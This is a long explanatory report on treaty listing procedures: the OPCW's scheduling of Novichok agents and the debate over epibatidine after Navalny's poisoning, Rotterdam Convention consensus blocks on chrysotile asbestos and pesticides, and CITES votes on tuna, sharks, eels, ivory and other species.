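By April 2019 both proposals were due to go before the same session of the conference, and Russia was unlikely to win a vote on either. When Russia opposed the budget that November, only 18 other states voted with it. The three sponsors of the joint proposal could probably have passed it with a two-thirds majority, but Russia, which they suspected of making the agents, could then have said that its opponents had imposed the listing.

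The two lists were also fairly easy to combine. On the website Costanzi Research, the chemist Stefano Costanzi explains that the joint proposal was similar to Russia's first two groups but broader. Russia's third and fourth groups covered chemicals that the joint proposal left out, and only the fifth was seriously disputed. Costanzi and Gregory Koblentz, who studies chemical and biological weapons policy, had recommended in a journal article that the parties adopt the joint proposal together with Russia's third and fourth groups, and that Russia drop the fifth.

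Diplomats from the four countries consulted over the summer with the secretariat's help, and on 24 September Russia submitted a modified proposal without the fifth group, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Costanzi adds that Russia replaced its first two groups with the joint proposal's versions. The text the conference adopted still has Russia's narrower wording for those groups, but this makes no practical difference because the joint proposal's families already cover the chemicals in them.

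On 27 November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus, under one agenda item and with one stroke of the gavel. McLeish reports spontaneous applause. Kimball writes in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that Russia changed its position after the other states accepted its alternative list. He gives the date of adoption as 28 November, but both decisions are dated 27 November. Legally these were two decisions, and the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), which adopted the joint proposal, does not mention the Russian one. Because the proposals were adopted together, neither side could secure its own listing and then oppose the other's.

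The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the joint proposal, according to Costanzi. Kelle gives the date as 20 June. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) lists them as in force for Canada only on 5 February 2021, even though Canada had co-sponsored the proposal and Article XV sets a single date for all parties. The later date may reflect Canada's own implementing rules.

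If no state had objected, the joint proposal would have taken effect around October 2019. Russia's objection delayed controls on the two main Novichok families by about eight months, and the deal that ended the dispute added two entries that the joint proposal lacked.

### What the listing added and what it missed

Schedule 1 gained one more Novichok and a family of carbamates in addition to the two large families, one of which includes the Salisbury agent. The carbamates are chemically unrelated to the Novichoks but affect the body in a similar way, and the United States researched them as weapons during the Cold War. Costanzi says the benefit was in verification, because the convention already prohibited using any of these chemicals as weapons.

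He and Koblentz saw three gaps. The one Novichok listed individually belongs to a family whose other members remain unlisted. Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist who worked in the Soviet programme and later published what he knew, had described another family that no schedule covers. Nobody had systematically assessed the ingredients for making Novichoks, so a buyer might order some of them without attracting attention.

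According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, governments with existing Schedule 1 laboratories that held the newly listed chemicals had to submit initial declarations within 30 days of entry into force, with inspections to follow as soon as possible. It is unclear how many states this affected, but Kelle infers that some had something to declare because several of the chemicals later appeared in the OPCW's handbook. In 2021 and 2022 the Council also approved reference data for the OPCW's analytical database. These data help laboratories recognise the substances in samples, and may be the most useful result of the listing for investigating a poisoning.

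On 20 August 2020, some ten weeks after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from poisoning. Germany asked the OPCW for help, and the analysis found a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself in any of the schedules. Kelle concluded that a list can never fully put a general prohibition into practice and recommended that the parties reaffirm the general purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference.

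Costanzi and Koblentz proposed extending the list, while Kelle proposed relying on it less. Wider entries are most useful against a programme large enough to need factories, ingredients and shipments, which declarations and inspections can reveal. They do much less against an assassination, because routine inspections will miss a few milligrams made in a laboratory that its government conceals.

### Epibatidine, 2024 to 2026

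Navalny died in a Russian prison on 16 February 2024, and the Russian authorities attributed his death to natural causes. Two years later the United Kingdom, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands announced that their national laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from him. According to the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), poisoning was "highly likely the cause of death". Epibatidine, a toxin that occurs naturally in South American frogs and that chemists can also synthesise, is not in any of the Convention's schedules.

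The United Kingdom notified the OPCW the same day. Russia rejected the accusation and disputed that the OPCW could discuss it. Its representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, argued that toxins fall under a different treaty, the 1972 convention on biological and toxin weapons, according to *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту, в которой отвергает обвинения в отравлении* in The Insider, an independent Russian outlet.

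This argument is weak because the convention's definition of a toxic chemical applies "regardless of their origin or their method of production". The United States told the Council in March 2026 that saxitoxin, another natural poison, is already on the schedules, and asked whether Russia would also question the convention's application to saxitoxin. Barry de Vries, a legal scholar writing in the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026), concludes that both treaties apply. He thinks the five governments chose the chemical one because it has inspectors and investigators, while the biological one has no means of verification.

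De Vries also points out that the schedules include few toxins, so most toxins are not subject to routine declaration and inspection. As of late November 2026, no government appears to have proposed listing epibatidine. The governments that accused Russia have responded in other ways. The European Union imposed sanctions on six people on 3 July 2026, according to UNN's *The EU has extended the sanctions mechanism*, and the Council of the EU's decision cites the epibatidine in Navalny's samples.

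In October the United Kingdom backed a plan for a network of laboratories able to analyse biological toxins, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. The Council agreed to the plan by consensus.

The conference met in The Hague from 23 to 27 November 2026. TASS, the Russian state news agency, listed the budget, elections to the Council, a report on the convention's implementation and international cooperation in peaceful chemistry as its business, but no change to the schedules. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain repeated that Russia had highly likely killed Navalny with epibatidine. It asked for reform of verification at the 2028 review conference but did not ask for epibatidine to be added to the schedules. Delegates may have discussed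 the schedules informally, but there is no public sign of it.

There are reasonable grounds for leaving epibatidine unlisted. The convention already prohibits its use as a poison, and routine inspections are unlikely to find the tiny amount needed to kill someone. Pharmacologists have also studied it in the search for new painkillers, which makes it an awkward candidate for Schedule 1, where one criterion is that a chemical has little or no peaceful use. The case for listing it is that laboratories holding it would have to be declared, and Russia could no longer present the toxin as a matter for another treaty.

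Russia could not stop a proposal in the Council, where it has had no seat since losing one in 2023. It failed to regain a seat in November 2026, winning 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111, according to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*. Tarabrin complained that a bloc of allied states now held more than a third of the seats and could change the convention as it wished. The Council needs a two-thirds majority to make a recommendation, so a bloc of that size could block one but could not pass one alone. Any party can still send the matter to the conference by objecting, even without a seat. If the 46 states that supported Russia also voted against a listing there, its sponsors would need 92 votes. An election is only a rough guide to how governments would vote on a toxin, but Poland's total suggests that the sponsors could get that many.

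## Consensus rules and the blocking of chrysotile asbestos

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a fibrous mineral that builders use in cement roofing and pipes. The conference of the parties to the Rotterdam Convention considered it at ten consecutive meetings from October 2006 to May 2025 but never listed it. A single objecting party can keep a chemical off the treaty's main list.

### The path to Annex III

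The Rotterdam Convention has 167 parties. Listing a chemical in its Annex III starts a procedure called prior informed consent, in which each party states whether it will accept imports and on what conditions, and exporting parties must make their companies comply. The listing does not ban the chemical. Countries with few toxicologists gain the most, because they receive information about the hazards and the exporter's government has to help enforce a refusal.

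According to a brochure from the Rotterdam Convention (2023), a government that has banned or severely restricted a chemical notifies the secretariat. Once parties in at least two of the convention's regions have done so, the Chemical Review Committee, a group of experts appointed by the conference, checks their notifications against the criteria in Annex II. If at least one notification from each of two regions passes, the committee recommends listing the chemical and drafts a decision guidance document to inform importers of the chemical's uses and why those governments acted. A developing country can also propose listing a single pesticide product that is causing harm under local conditions.

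The committee checks whether each notifying government assessed the chemical's risks under its own country's conditions of use before acting. It does not assess those risks itself. Many notifications do not meet this requirement. At one recent meeting, the committee reviewed 35 notifications on 18 pesticides, and IISD reports that many of the bans did not follow such a risk evaluation.

The conference then decides by consensus and cannot resort to a vote if consensus fails. A listing binds every party from a date set in the decision. Article 22 allows a three-fourths vote only on the treaty's other annexes, and each party has a year to opt out of changes to those annexes.

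### Chrysotile from 2006 to 2025

By 2006, Annex III covered every type of asbestos except chrysotile, and the Chemical Review Committee had found that chrysotile met the criteria too. Most delegations at that year's meeting in Geneva agreed, but Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia and Ukraine objected. Swissinfo's *Asbestos impasse "tragic for public health"* reports that environmentalists following the talks said Canada, whose province of Quebec mined and exported chrysotile, led the opposition. It also cites a World Health Organization estimate that asbestos-related diseases killed at least 90,000 people a year.

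The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat (2006), a campaign group that kept a country-by-country record of the debate, notes that Indonesia sided with Canada and wanted to wait until 2008. An observer from Iraq praised asbestos-cement roofing and asked the committee to suggest affordable substitutes. The meeting's president reminded delegates more than once that a listing would not ban sales.

*Canada Again Serves as Roadblock at Rotterdam Convention on Asbestos*, published by the international union federation IndustriALL, lists India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, the Philippines, Ukraine and Vietnam as the states that blocked the listing when the conference met again in 2008. It says that Canadian delegates kept a low profile in the meeting and organised the opposition behind the scenes. This is a partisan account, since unions were campaigning for the listing, but in June 2011 Canada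 blocked consensus openly. It was the only objector at first, but within hours Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine and Vietnam had rejoined it in opposing the listing.

Canada's delegates said their country promoted safe and controlled use of chrysotile at home and abroad, though hardly anyone in Canada still used it by then. That policy was a weak reason to oppose the listing, because importers need the information a listing provides to control how the mineral is used.

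In September 2012 the Canadian government announced that it would stop opposing the listing, but this did not change the result. At the next meeting, in May 2013, Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe, Kyrgyzstan, Vietnam and India said they would block it, according to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Rotterdam Convention 2013* (2013), which called Russia the leader of the campaign. Zimbabwe had attended the 2006 meeting only as an observer, so it could not have blocked the listing then.

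In 2015 the parties set up a working group to study why some listings failed. SPREP records that in 2017 the conference listed four other chemicals and deferred chrysotile again, along with three pesticides. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 8 May 2019* (2019) described the differences over chrysotile as "insurmountable". The 2022 meeting also ended without agreement on chrysotile, and in 2023 six parties opposed listing it.

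Six countries again opposed listing chrysotile in May 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Triple Conference of the Parties* (2025) names them as Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, India and Zimbabwe. Belarus had only just joined the convention, and delegates had welcomed it as a new party when the meeting opened.

### Disputes about evidence and disputes about trade

The secretariat told the 2025 meeting that the conference had agreed in 2006 that chrysotile met the listing criteria. The six opponents still argued that chrysotile did not meet them, because scientific evidence of harm to health was lacking and because chrysotile was economically important. In 2011, Ukraine and Kazakhstan had also complained of a lack of scientific data.

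Economic importance is not among the criteria. The argument about health would count only if it showed that the notifying governments had failed to evaluate the risk properly, and the committee had already checked their evaluations. Several delegations openly gave other reasons. Swissinfo reported in 2006 that Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine and India mainly feared that tighter trade rules would lead to pressure for stricter regulation at home.

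The conference formally agreed that four pesticides met the criteria for listing, and then failed to list them: a strong liquid form of the weedkiller paraquat in 2013, a concentrated form of the insecticide fenthion in 2015, the insecticide carbosulfan in 2017 and the weedkiller acetochlor in 2019. Parties that joined in that agreement but still objected to listing were no longer disputing the evidence, at least as the treaty defines it.

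Opponents of a listing mainly argue that it raises costs for farmers. According to the draft meeting report of the Rotterdam Convention (2025), the EU cites a study of four pesticides that found no conclusive evidence of an effect on prices or trade. That is a small sample, and a lack of conclusive evidence does not rule out an effect.

Opponents also object to the consequences that other organisations attach to an Annex III listing. Guidelines from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization use Annex III as one criterion for calling a pesticide highly hazardous, and a separate international framework aims to end the use of highly hazardous pesticides in farming by 2035. Brazil and Argentina say that private certification schemes treat a listing as a ban, so farmers who use a listed pesticide cannot certify their crops. Supporters of listing often answer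 that it only provides information, which is true of the treaty itself but not of how other organisations use its list.

Observers at the 2025 meeting replied that the major certification bodies had already classed the blocked pesticides as hazardous. If so, keeping these pesticides off Annex III does little for the farmers' access to markets.

Brazil also argued that the committee relies on poor-quality national bans when it recommends chemicals. The committee rejects a high share of the notifications it receives, which supports Brazil's view of their quality but also suggests that the weak ones do not reach the conference.

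### The chemicals that were still waiting in 2025

In 2025 the conference considered ten chemicals recommended for listing and listed two, carbosulfan and the fenthion product. Only two parties had opposed each of these in 2023, and none did in 2025. The table shows how long each of the ten had waited. The information on objectors comes from the meeting records, including *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025), a daily report on the negotiations.

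| Chemical | First before the conference | Meetings without agreement | Conference has agreed that criteria are met | Objectors named in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysotile asbestos | 2006 | 10 | Yes, 2006 | Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, India, Zimbabwe |
| Paraquat, strong liquid products | 2013 | 7 | Yes, 2013 | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Guyana, Paraguay, Venezuela |
| Fenthion, concentrated product | 2015 | 5 | Yes, 2015 | None; listed |
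| Carbosulfan | 2017 | 4 | Yes, 2017 | None; listed |
| Acetochlor | 2019 | 4 | Yes, 2019 | Several, not named |
| Iprodione (fungicide) | 2023 | 2 | No | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Iran |
| Paraquat, all forms | 2025 | 1 | No | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Paraguay, Venezuela |
| Methyl bromide (fumigant) | 2025 | 1 | No | Russia, Iran; India had reservations |
| Mercury | 2025 | 1 | No | Russia, Kyrgyzstan, Argentina |
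| Chlorpyrifos (insecticide) | 2025 | 1 | No | Russia |

Some opponents of listing the last five chemicals in the table would not agree that these chemicals met the criteria. At earlier meetings, the conference had usually recorded agreement that the criteria were met and deferred only the listing. A government that withholds this agreement can present a trade objection as a scientific one, though some of the doubts may be sincere.

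Analysts at the Earth Negotiations Bulletin wrote that countries using fenthion and carbosulfan had held up those listings, and that producer countries were behind almost all the other blocked listings. The producer explanation fits chrysotile, which Russia, Kazakhstan and Zimbabwe have mined. It fits paraquat less well, because the delegations that opposed listing it talked about weeds, food security and small farmers.

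Three of the blocked chemicals already come under stricter treaties. The Montreal Protocol controls methyl bromide, the Minamata Convention covers mercury, and the Stockholm Convention now lists chlorpyrifos. Some delegates feared that Rotterdam listings would duplicate these controls, and others worried that listing methyl bromide would disrupt its use to fumigate goods before shipping, which the Montreal Protocol permits. Negotiators agreed on a supplementary text to align the Rotterdam and Minamata conventions on mercury but could not agree to list mercury under Rotterdam.

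The duplication argument is hardest to accept for chlorpyrifos. Allan and colleagues report that several parties asked the objectors to explain their objections, since the Stockholm listing already qualified it as a highly hazardous pesticide. A Rotterdam listing could hardly add to the stigma.

### Attempts to change the rule

In October 2016, twelve African states proposed amending Article 22, which requires consensus. The conference discussed the amendment in 2017, and the sponsors withdrew it in 2019, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments*. A companion proposal on technical assistance was still on the agenda in 2025. The two proposals were linked because some developing countries say that help finding substitutes would let them support more listings.

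The parties did pass a different measure by vote in 2019. Annex VII, proposed by twelve states later joined by the EU, set up a committee to review whether parties were complying with the treaty. Only Iran objected to the revised text in the working group, according to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *The Rotterdam Convention 2019* (2019). When consensus failed in the full conference, with Russia, China and India also opposed, supporters requested the first vote in the convention's history. Article 22 allowed the vote because the consensus requirement applies only to Annex III. China asked whether parties without proper credentials could vote, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 9 May 2019* (2019). The conference adopted the annex, ending 15 years of negotiation.

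The new committee has probably made the queue for Annex III longer. IISD's *CRC 20 Conducts Reviews Amid Questions About Convention's Effectiveness* reports that in 2024 a member of the Chemical Review Committee spoke of a "landslide" of notifications, which many attributed to the compliance mechanism. Parties were notifying more of their bans, as the treaty requires, so the conference has more chemicals on which it could disagree.

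The most ambitious proposal came in October 2022 from Switzerland, Australia and Mali. Mali later withdrew and twelve other states joined, bringing the number of sponsors to 14. They wanted a new Annex VIII for chemicals that the committee had recommended but the conference had failed to list. Parties that ratified the change could add a chemical by a three-fourths vote, and the consent procedure would apply only to those parties. The chemical would stay on the conference's agenda for possible listing in Annex III.

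Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 May 2023* (2023) describes how opponents disputed both the content of the proposal and the procedure in May 2023. They said two lists would confuse importers. Delegates argued for two days over who should chair the working group. Russia and Saudi Arabia said the sponsors had revised their text so heavily that they had to resubmit it six months before a meeting. China argued that the proposal in effect changed Annex III, so Article 22 required consensus. The sponsors relied on Article 21, which allows a three-fourths vote on amendments to the treaty itself. Their reading of the treaty was better, since the proposal left the Annex III procedure as it was, but China was right that the purpose was to get around that procedure.

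On the last day Nigeria called for a vote. The president, Ana Berejiani, ruled that it could go ahead, and Russia appealed twice. The conference held three secret ballots over about six hours:

- 90 of 141 parties voting supported the president's ruling that the amendment could go to a vote.
- 95 of 141 supported her again after Russia objected that the text was not available in all UN languages.
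- 92 of 132 voted for the amendment, or 70%, when it needed 99.

If ten of the 40 opponents had abstained, 92 votes would have been enough. India pointed out that those 40 countries had more than half the world's population.

Even if the vote had succeeded, the amendment would have needed ratification by three-fourths of the parties, or about 125 states. Under the Basel Convention, a related treaty on hazardous waste, an amendment banning certain exports took from 1995 to 2019 to enter into force.

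By 2025 the reform proposals were more modest. Kazakhstan, one of the states blocking chrysotile, proposed dropping from the agenda any item the conference had not settled after three ordinary meetings, but withdrew the proposal after a debate. Under that rule, carbosulfan and fenthion would have left the agenda before the conference listed them, because they had failed at four and five meetings respectively. Brazil proposed a permanent committee on the convention's effectiveness, partly to oversee the Chemical Review Committee's work, but most parties rejected it.

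The conference adopted one idea that addresses the opponents' trade complaint, inviting the joint FAO and WHO expert meeting on pesticides to discuss whether listing in Annex III should remain a criterion for calling a pesticide highly hazardous. Removing that criterion might make some governments more willing to accept listings, but it would also make each listing matter less. The parties plan to take up the eight remaining chemicals again in Panama City in April 2027.

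### The case for consensus

In 2023 the Chinese delegation said that putting substantive matters to a vote subjects the minority to the majority and harms all parties. A practical version of this argument is that prior informed consent depends on exporting governments, which must pass on importers' decisions and stop shipments that breach them. If a vote had listed chrysotile in 2013 over the objections of Russia and Kazakhstan, both would have had to enforce a duty they had refused, with no right to opt out. They could have left the convention, or stayed and done little to enforce it.

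Consensus also gives the list authority. The countries that make and use each chemical on Annex III agreed to its listing, or at least did not object, so no exporter can dismiss a listing as imposed by a hostile majority. This may be one reason other organisations rely on the list.

Defenders of the rule say that it works, and in 2023 they cited the 54 chemicals then in Annex III. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's analysts replied that 27 of these were in the original treaty and 12 came from an interim committee, so the conference had added 15 in 17 years. It has added three more since. An importer can be confident that a listed chemical is hazardous, but it can infer nothing from a chemical's absence, because the conference has left off chemicals that it agrees meet the criteria.

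It is also unclear whether exporters would leave the Rotterdam Convention if they lost a vote. The Stockholm Convention allows voting and still has 186 parties, although it also lets parties opt out and offers them exemptions. Negotiators have much less to bargain over in a Rotterdam listing, because the consent procedure either applies to a chemical or does not. A three-fourths vote combined with an opt-out would protect exporters about as well as consensus does, while letting the other parties go ahead.

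Annex VIII would have worked much the same way. An exporting country that did not ratify it would have had no new duties, even when selling to a country that had. Russia could have kept exporting chrysotile, while importers would have gained a guidance document and a firmer basis for their own controls. The fear of driving exporters out of the treaty was therefore a poor reason to vote against the proposal. For a country that sells one of these chemicals or farms with it, the stronger objection was that certifiers and buyers might treat an Annex VIII listing like an Annex III listing.

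## Two-thirds votes on commercially valuable species

Under CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, a government opposing a listing needs more than a third of the votes cast to block it, whereas a single government can keep a chemical off the Rotterdam Convention's list. The treaty's 185 parties vote often. At their meeting in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in November and December 2025, they considered 50 proposals on species and held 46 votes in all, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties (CITES CoP20)* (2025).

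Appendix I bans nearly all international commercial trade, while Appendix II allows it with permits. Neither stops a country from catching a listed fish and selling it at home, which became a grievance in the debate over bluefin tuna.

### How a proposal reaches a vote

Any party to CITES can propose a change to Appendix I or II. Under Article XV of the 1973 convention, the secretariat consults the other parties and interested bodies, sends all parties the replies at least 30 days before the meeting, and gives its own recommendation. For commercially exploited fish and other aquatic species, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) also convenes a panel of experts to assess the proposal against the CITES criteria. The parties don't have to follow the secretariat's recommendation or the panel's assessment.

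Delegates first debate a proposal in Committee I, which handles biological matters. Under CITES's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the Parties* (2022), they try for consensus, and if they fail, the chair must propose a vote. Scanlon, who used to run the CITES secretariat, and Zhou call CITES "a voting convention" and recall that parties have sometimes insisted on this rule when a chair hesitated. A proposal passes if at least two-thirds of the parties voting yes or no vote yes. A sponsor can narrow a proposal during the meeting but cannot widen it again. If there are several versions, delegates vote first on the one that restricts trade least.

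The committee only makes a recommendation. The full conference, or plenary, normally decides on it without discussion, but a third of those voting can open a debate, which gives the losing side a second chance. The plenary's decision is final for that meeting, and the next meeting may be three years away. The parties can also delay a listing beyond the usual 90 days, and in 2025 they delayed several marine listings by 18 months.

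### Secret ballots

Delegates usually vote electronically. Each country's vote appears on a screen immediately and later in the published record. The rules discourage secret ballots except in elections, but any delegate can ask for one, and the chair must hold it if ten others second the request. The parties chose that number in 1994. According to the Species Survival Network (SSN), an alliance of campaign groups, the draft required only five seconders but allowed the chair to refuse. The parties removed the chair's power to refuse and raised the number to ten.

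At Samarkand, the parties decided most of the contested proposals on animals by secret ballot, usually at the request of a listing's opponents. Japan requested secret ballots on eels and gulper sharks, and Indonesia requested them on sea cucumbers and two groups of rays.

One morning's votes give a rough idea of how much secrecy matters. On 28 November Saint Lucia could not find ten seconders for a secret ballot on manta and devil rays, so the committee voted openly. Indonesia, supported by China, proposed moving only two species of the family to Appendix I. The proposal lost by 17 votes to 108, with 10 abstentions, according to CITES's *Acta resumida de la séptima sesión del Comité I* (2025). Over the next 80 minutes the committee held secret ballots on stricter controls for giant guitarfishes and wedgefishes, which are also rays. In the first, 23 parties voted against, and in the second,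 20 did. Some governments may have opposed in secret what they would not oppose in public, but the questions differed and the gap is only three to six votes.

*Comparing research on rules of procedures and the voting rules* (Zhou, Zeng and Jin, 2025) analyses CITES votes since 1997 and recommends keeping the secret ballot because it protects small and medium-sized countries. A small state can vote against a large trading partner without fear of losing aid or a market. Secrecy also prevents its parliament and citizens from checking how its delegates voted.

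### Bluefin tuna, 2010

In March 2010, at the CITES meeting in Doha, Monaco proposed putting Atlantic bluefin tuna in Appendix I. The species is a luxury sushi fish, and Japan bought three-quarters of the world's catch that year, according to Fox News. A separate treaty body, the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), sets the catch limits.

Most of the expert advice favoured Monaco's proposal. The secretariat had recommended approval in February (The Independent, *UN wildlife agency backs ban on bluefin tuna trade*, 2010), and its head told delegates as the meeting opened that the tuna met the criteria for a total ban (Taipei Times, 2010). A majority of the FAO panel agreed, and every member thought the species qualified for at least Appendix II.

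CITES's *Compte rendu résumé de la huitième séance du Comité I* (2010) records the debate on Atlantic bluefin tuna, which took one afternoon, 18 March. Monaco said that ICCAT had set quotas above its own scientists' advice and that the average size of the fish had halved. Japan replied that ICCAT had agreed in November 2009 to cut the catch limit by 40%, enough to rebuild the stock by 2022. Japan also thought it unfair that developed countries could keep catching the fish for their home markets after a trade ban. Canada, Turkey, South Korea and several others wanted to leave the matter to ICCAT. Tunisia, Grenada and the United Arab Emirates worried about fishing communities.

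The European Union offered a softer version. The listing would not apply until May 2011, and a CITES committee would first check whether ICCAT had adopted a recovery plan that followed scientific advice. If ICCAT had, the parties would vote by post on removing the tuna from Appendix I. Japan pointed out that the CITES criteria do not allow a species to leave Appendix I without spending time in Appendix II.

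Libya then demanded an immediate vote, and Sudan seconded the motion. Monaco and the EU wanted more time to negotiate, but the parties voted 72 to 53 to close the debate, with 3 abstentions. The chair ruled that delegates could not vote secretly on a procedural question, so the regional breakdown is public. It shows that 32 of 37 European parties voted to continue the debate, while 26 of 33 African parties and 22 of 26 Asian parties voted to close it.

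Iceland obtained secret ballots for the two votes that followed. The EU's version received 43 of the 77 votes it needed, with 72 against and 14 abstentions. Monaco's original received 20, with 68 against and 30 abstentions. More time would probably not have saved the proposal, since even the EU's milder version was 34 votes short.

Later events supported Japan's argument more than they supported the vote. The stock grew under ICCAT's lower catch limits, and in 2021 IUCN, which keeps the Red List of threatened species, moved Atlantic bluefin from "endangered" to "least concern". But the recovery does not show that the proposal was pointless, because ICCAT's members may have been stricter because they had nearly lost control of the fish.

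### Sharks, 2013 to 2025

The Doha meeting also rejected proposals by the EU and the United States to list eight species of shark, according to *CITES* (2010), a blog post by the ocean campaign group Oceana. In Bangkok three years later, the parties listed five of the eight in Appendix II (the oceanic whitetip, the porbeagle and three hammerheads), along with the manta rays. They added silky sharks, thresher sharks and devil rays in 2016, and mako sharks, wedgefishes and giant guitarfishes in 2019. In 2022 they listed the requiem sharks, a large family that supplies much of the fin trade.

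By 2025, most states asking for shark listings had the animals in their own waters. Panama, Brazil, Ecuador, the Maldives, Benin and Senegal each presented a proposal at Samarkand, and the United Kingdom presented one on gulper sharks. Senegal had opposed the tuna listing in 2010 because of the cost to its fishing fleet.

The debate on Panama's proposal to move the oceanic whitetip to Appendix I shows who made up the coalition. According to CITES's *Acta resumida de la sexta sesión del Comité I* (2025), Zimbabwe supported the move for the African group and Chile for eleven other Latin American and Caribbean states. Fiji, New Zealand, Oman, Pakistan and Sri Lanka also spoke in favour. China opposed the move because it thought the species did not meet the criteria, and the FAO panel had reached the same view. The committee approved the move by 110 votes to 22, with 6 abstentions.

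The EU belongs to this coalition too, and its 27 member states vote as a bloc. If all 27 had abstained on the whitetip proposal, it would still have passed by 83 votes to 22. If they had voted against it, the count would have been 83 to 49, or 63% in favour, and it would have failed. The African, Latin American and island states can therefore pass a shark listing if the EU abstains, but not if it votes against.

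### Eels, 2025

Earlier the same day, the parties had heavily defeated a proposal from the EU, Honduras and Panama to list the whole eel genus, with an 18-month delay before the listing took effect. The parties had listed the European eel in Appendix II in 2007, and smugglers trade its young, known as glass eels, for fattening on farms. The proposal covered the whole genus because young eels of different species look much alike.

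Opponents argued that other eel populations were healthy and that rapid DNA tests could already tell the species apart. They also said the proposal would be hard to enforce and would harm people who make their living from eel fishing. Japan, a major consumer, asked for a secret ballot. The committee rejected the proposal by 100 votes to 35, with 8 abstentions (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

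The EU and the United Kingdom later declared that they had voted yes, and the United States that it had voted no. If all 27 EU members voted, only eight other parties supported the listing. Five of those eight would be the two co-sponsors and the three governments that spoke for it (the United Kingdom, Israel and Monaco). The French campaign group Robin des Bois says in *Eight pieces of good news and two pieces of bad news* (2025) that China, the United States and Canada had announced their opposition long before the meeting.

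The shark coalition had little reason to follow the EU on eels. Governments asking for shark controls would have to apply them in their own waters, but under the eel proposal, fishers in Asia and the Americas would have had to accept permits mainly to protect a European species. Instead of a listing, the committee agreed on a resolution urging parties to act against illegal eel trade.

### Ivory, rhino horn and recovered species

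A party that wants to loosen controls also needs a two-thirds majority. Namibia asked the conference in Samarkand for permission to sell its registered stocks of ivory and rhino horn, and the committee rejected all three proposals in secret ballots. The ivory proposal lost by 81 votes to 22 with 14 abstentions, the white rhino horn proposal by 70 to 31 with 18 abstentions, and the black rhino horn proposal by 80 to 28 with 9 abstentions. Opponents feared that legal sales would help conceal poaching, and some blamed an approved sale of ivory in 2008 for an increase in poaching.

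Kazakhstan's proposal passed, although Namibia's had failed. Kazakhstan's saiga, an antelope that poachers kill for its horn, had recovered from 21,000 animals in 2003 to nearly 4 million in 2025. The parties exempted these saiga from the ban on commercial exports after Kazakhstan agreed to extra safeguards with the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom. Mongolia objected because its own herds are still fragile. The parties also removed the bontebok, another antelope, from Appendix II because its numbers had recovered. Wild bontebok live only in South Africa, so the change does not threaten herds in other countries, whereas reopening the ivory market could lead poachers to kill elephants in Kenya or Niger.

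### Second chances and the weight of an abstention

Sponsors reopened five proposals in the Samarkand plenary after losing in committee, and four passed in narrower form. Tajikistan's proposal to put the striped hyena in Appendix I had received 75 votes for and 47 against in committee, with 13 abstentions, seven short of the 82 it needed. In plenary the parties agreed by consensus to list it in Appendix II. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, several parties later said that delegates had not properly considered the local evidence, some of it published only in Russian. Sponsors of a tarantula listing dropped 14 similar species, and Argentina added a zero quota for wild specimens to its request to relax controls on a conifer.

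The exception was a proposal on six species of sea cucumber. It failed in committee by 76 votes to 50, with 9 abstentions. A version with a longer delay before taking effect then failed in plenary by 72 votes to 59, with 8 abstentions.

The closest vote was on guggul, a shrub whose resin is used in traditional medicine. Among the countries where it grows, India and Oman opposed listing it in Appendix II, while Pakistan supported it. The committee rejected the EU's proposal. On the last day, Pakistan reopened the debate and offered to exempt finished products packaged for retail sale. The plenary then adopted the listing by 79 votes to 39, with 15 abstentions.

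The proposal passed with 79 yes votes, the minimum needed for a two-thirds majority of the 118 votes that counted. If one of the 15 abstaining governments had voted no, the sponsors would have needed 80 and the listing would have failed. If abstentions had counted in the total, the proposal would have needed 89.

### Whether votes follow trade or biology

Conservation groups often complain that trade interests outweigh biology at CITES. FAO panels judge proposals on marine species against the treaty's criteria before anyone votes, so their advice offers a way to test this complaint for those species. The table compares that advice with the committee's decisions on tuna in 2010 and on seven proposals in 2025.

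| Proposal | FAO panel's advice | Vote (for, against, abstaining) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic bluefin tuna, Appendix I (2010) | Majority in favour | 20, 68, 30 | Rejected |
| Oceanic whitetip shark, from II to I | Criteria not met | 110, 22, 6 | Adopted |
| School shark and smoothhounds, Appendix II | Criteria not met | Consensus | Adopted |
| Giant guitarfishes, zero quota for wild exports | Criteria not met | 105, 23, 7 | Adopted |
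| Wedgefishes, zero quota for wild exports | Too little data | 118, 20, 2 | Adopted |
| Gulper sharks, Appendix II | Data do not show that criteria are met | 113, 19, 6 | Adopted |
| Six sea cucumbers, Appendix II | Criteria not met | 50, 76, 9 | Rejected |
| Golden sandfish (a sea cucumber), Appendix II | Criteria met | Consensus | Adopted |

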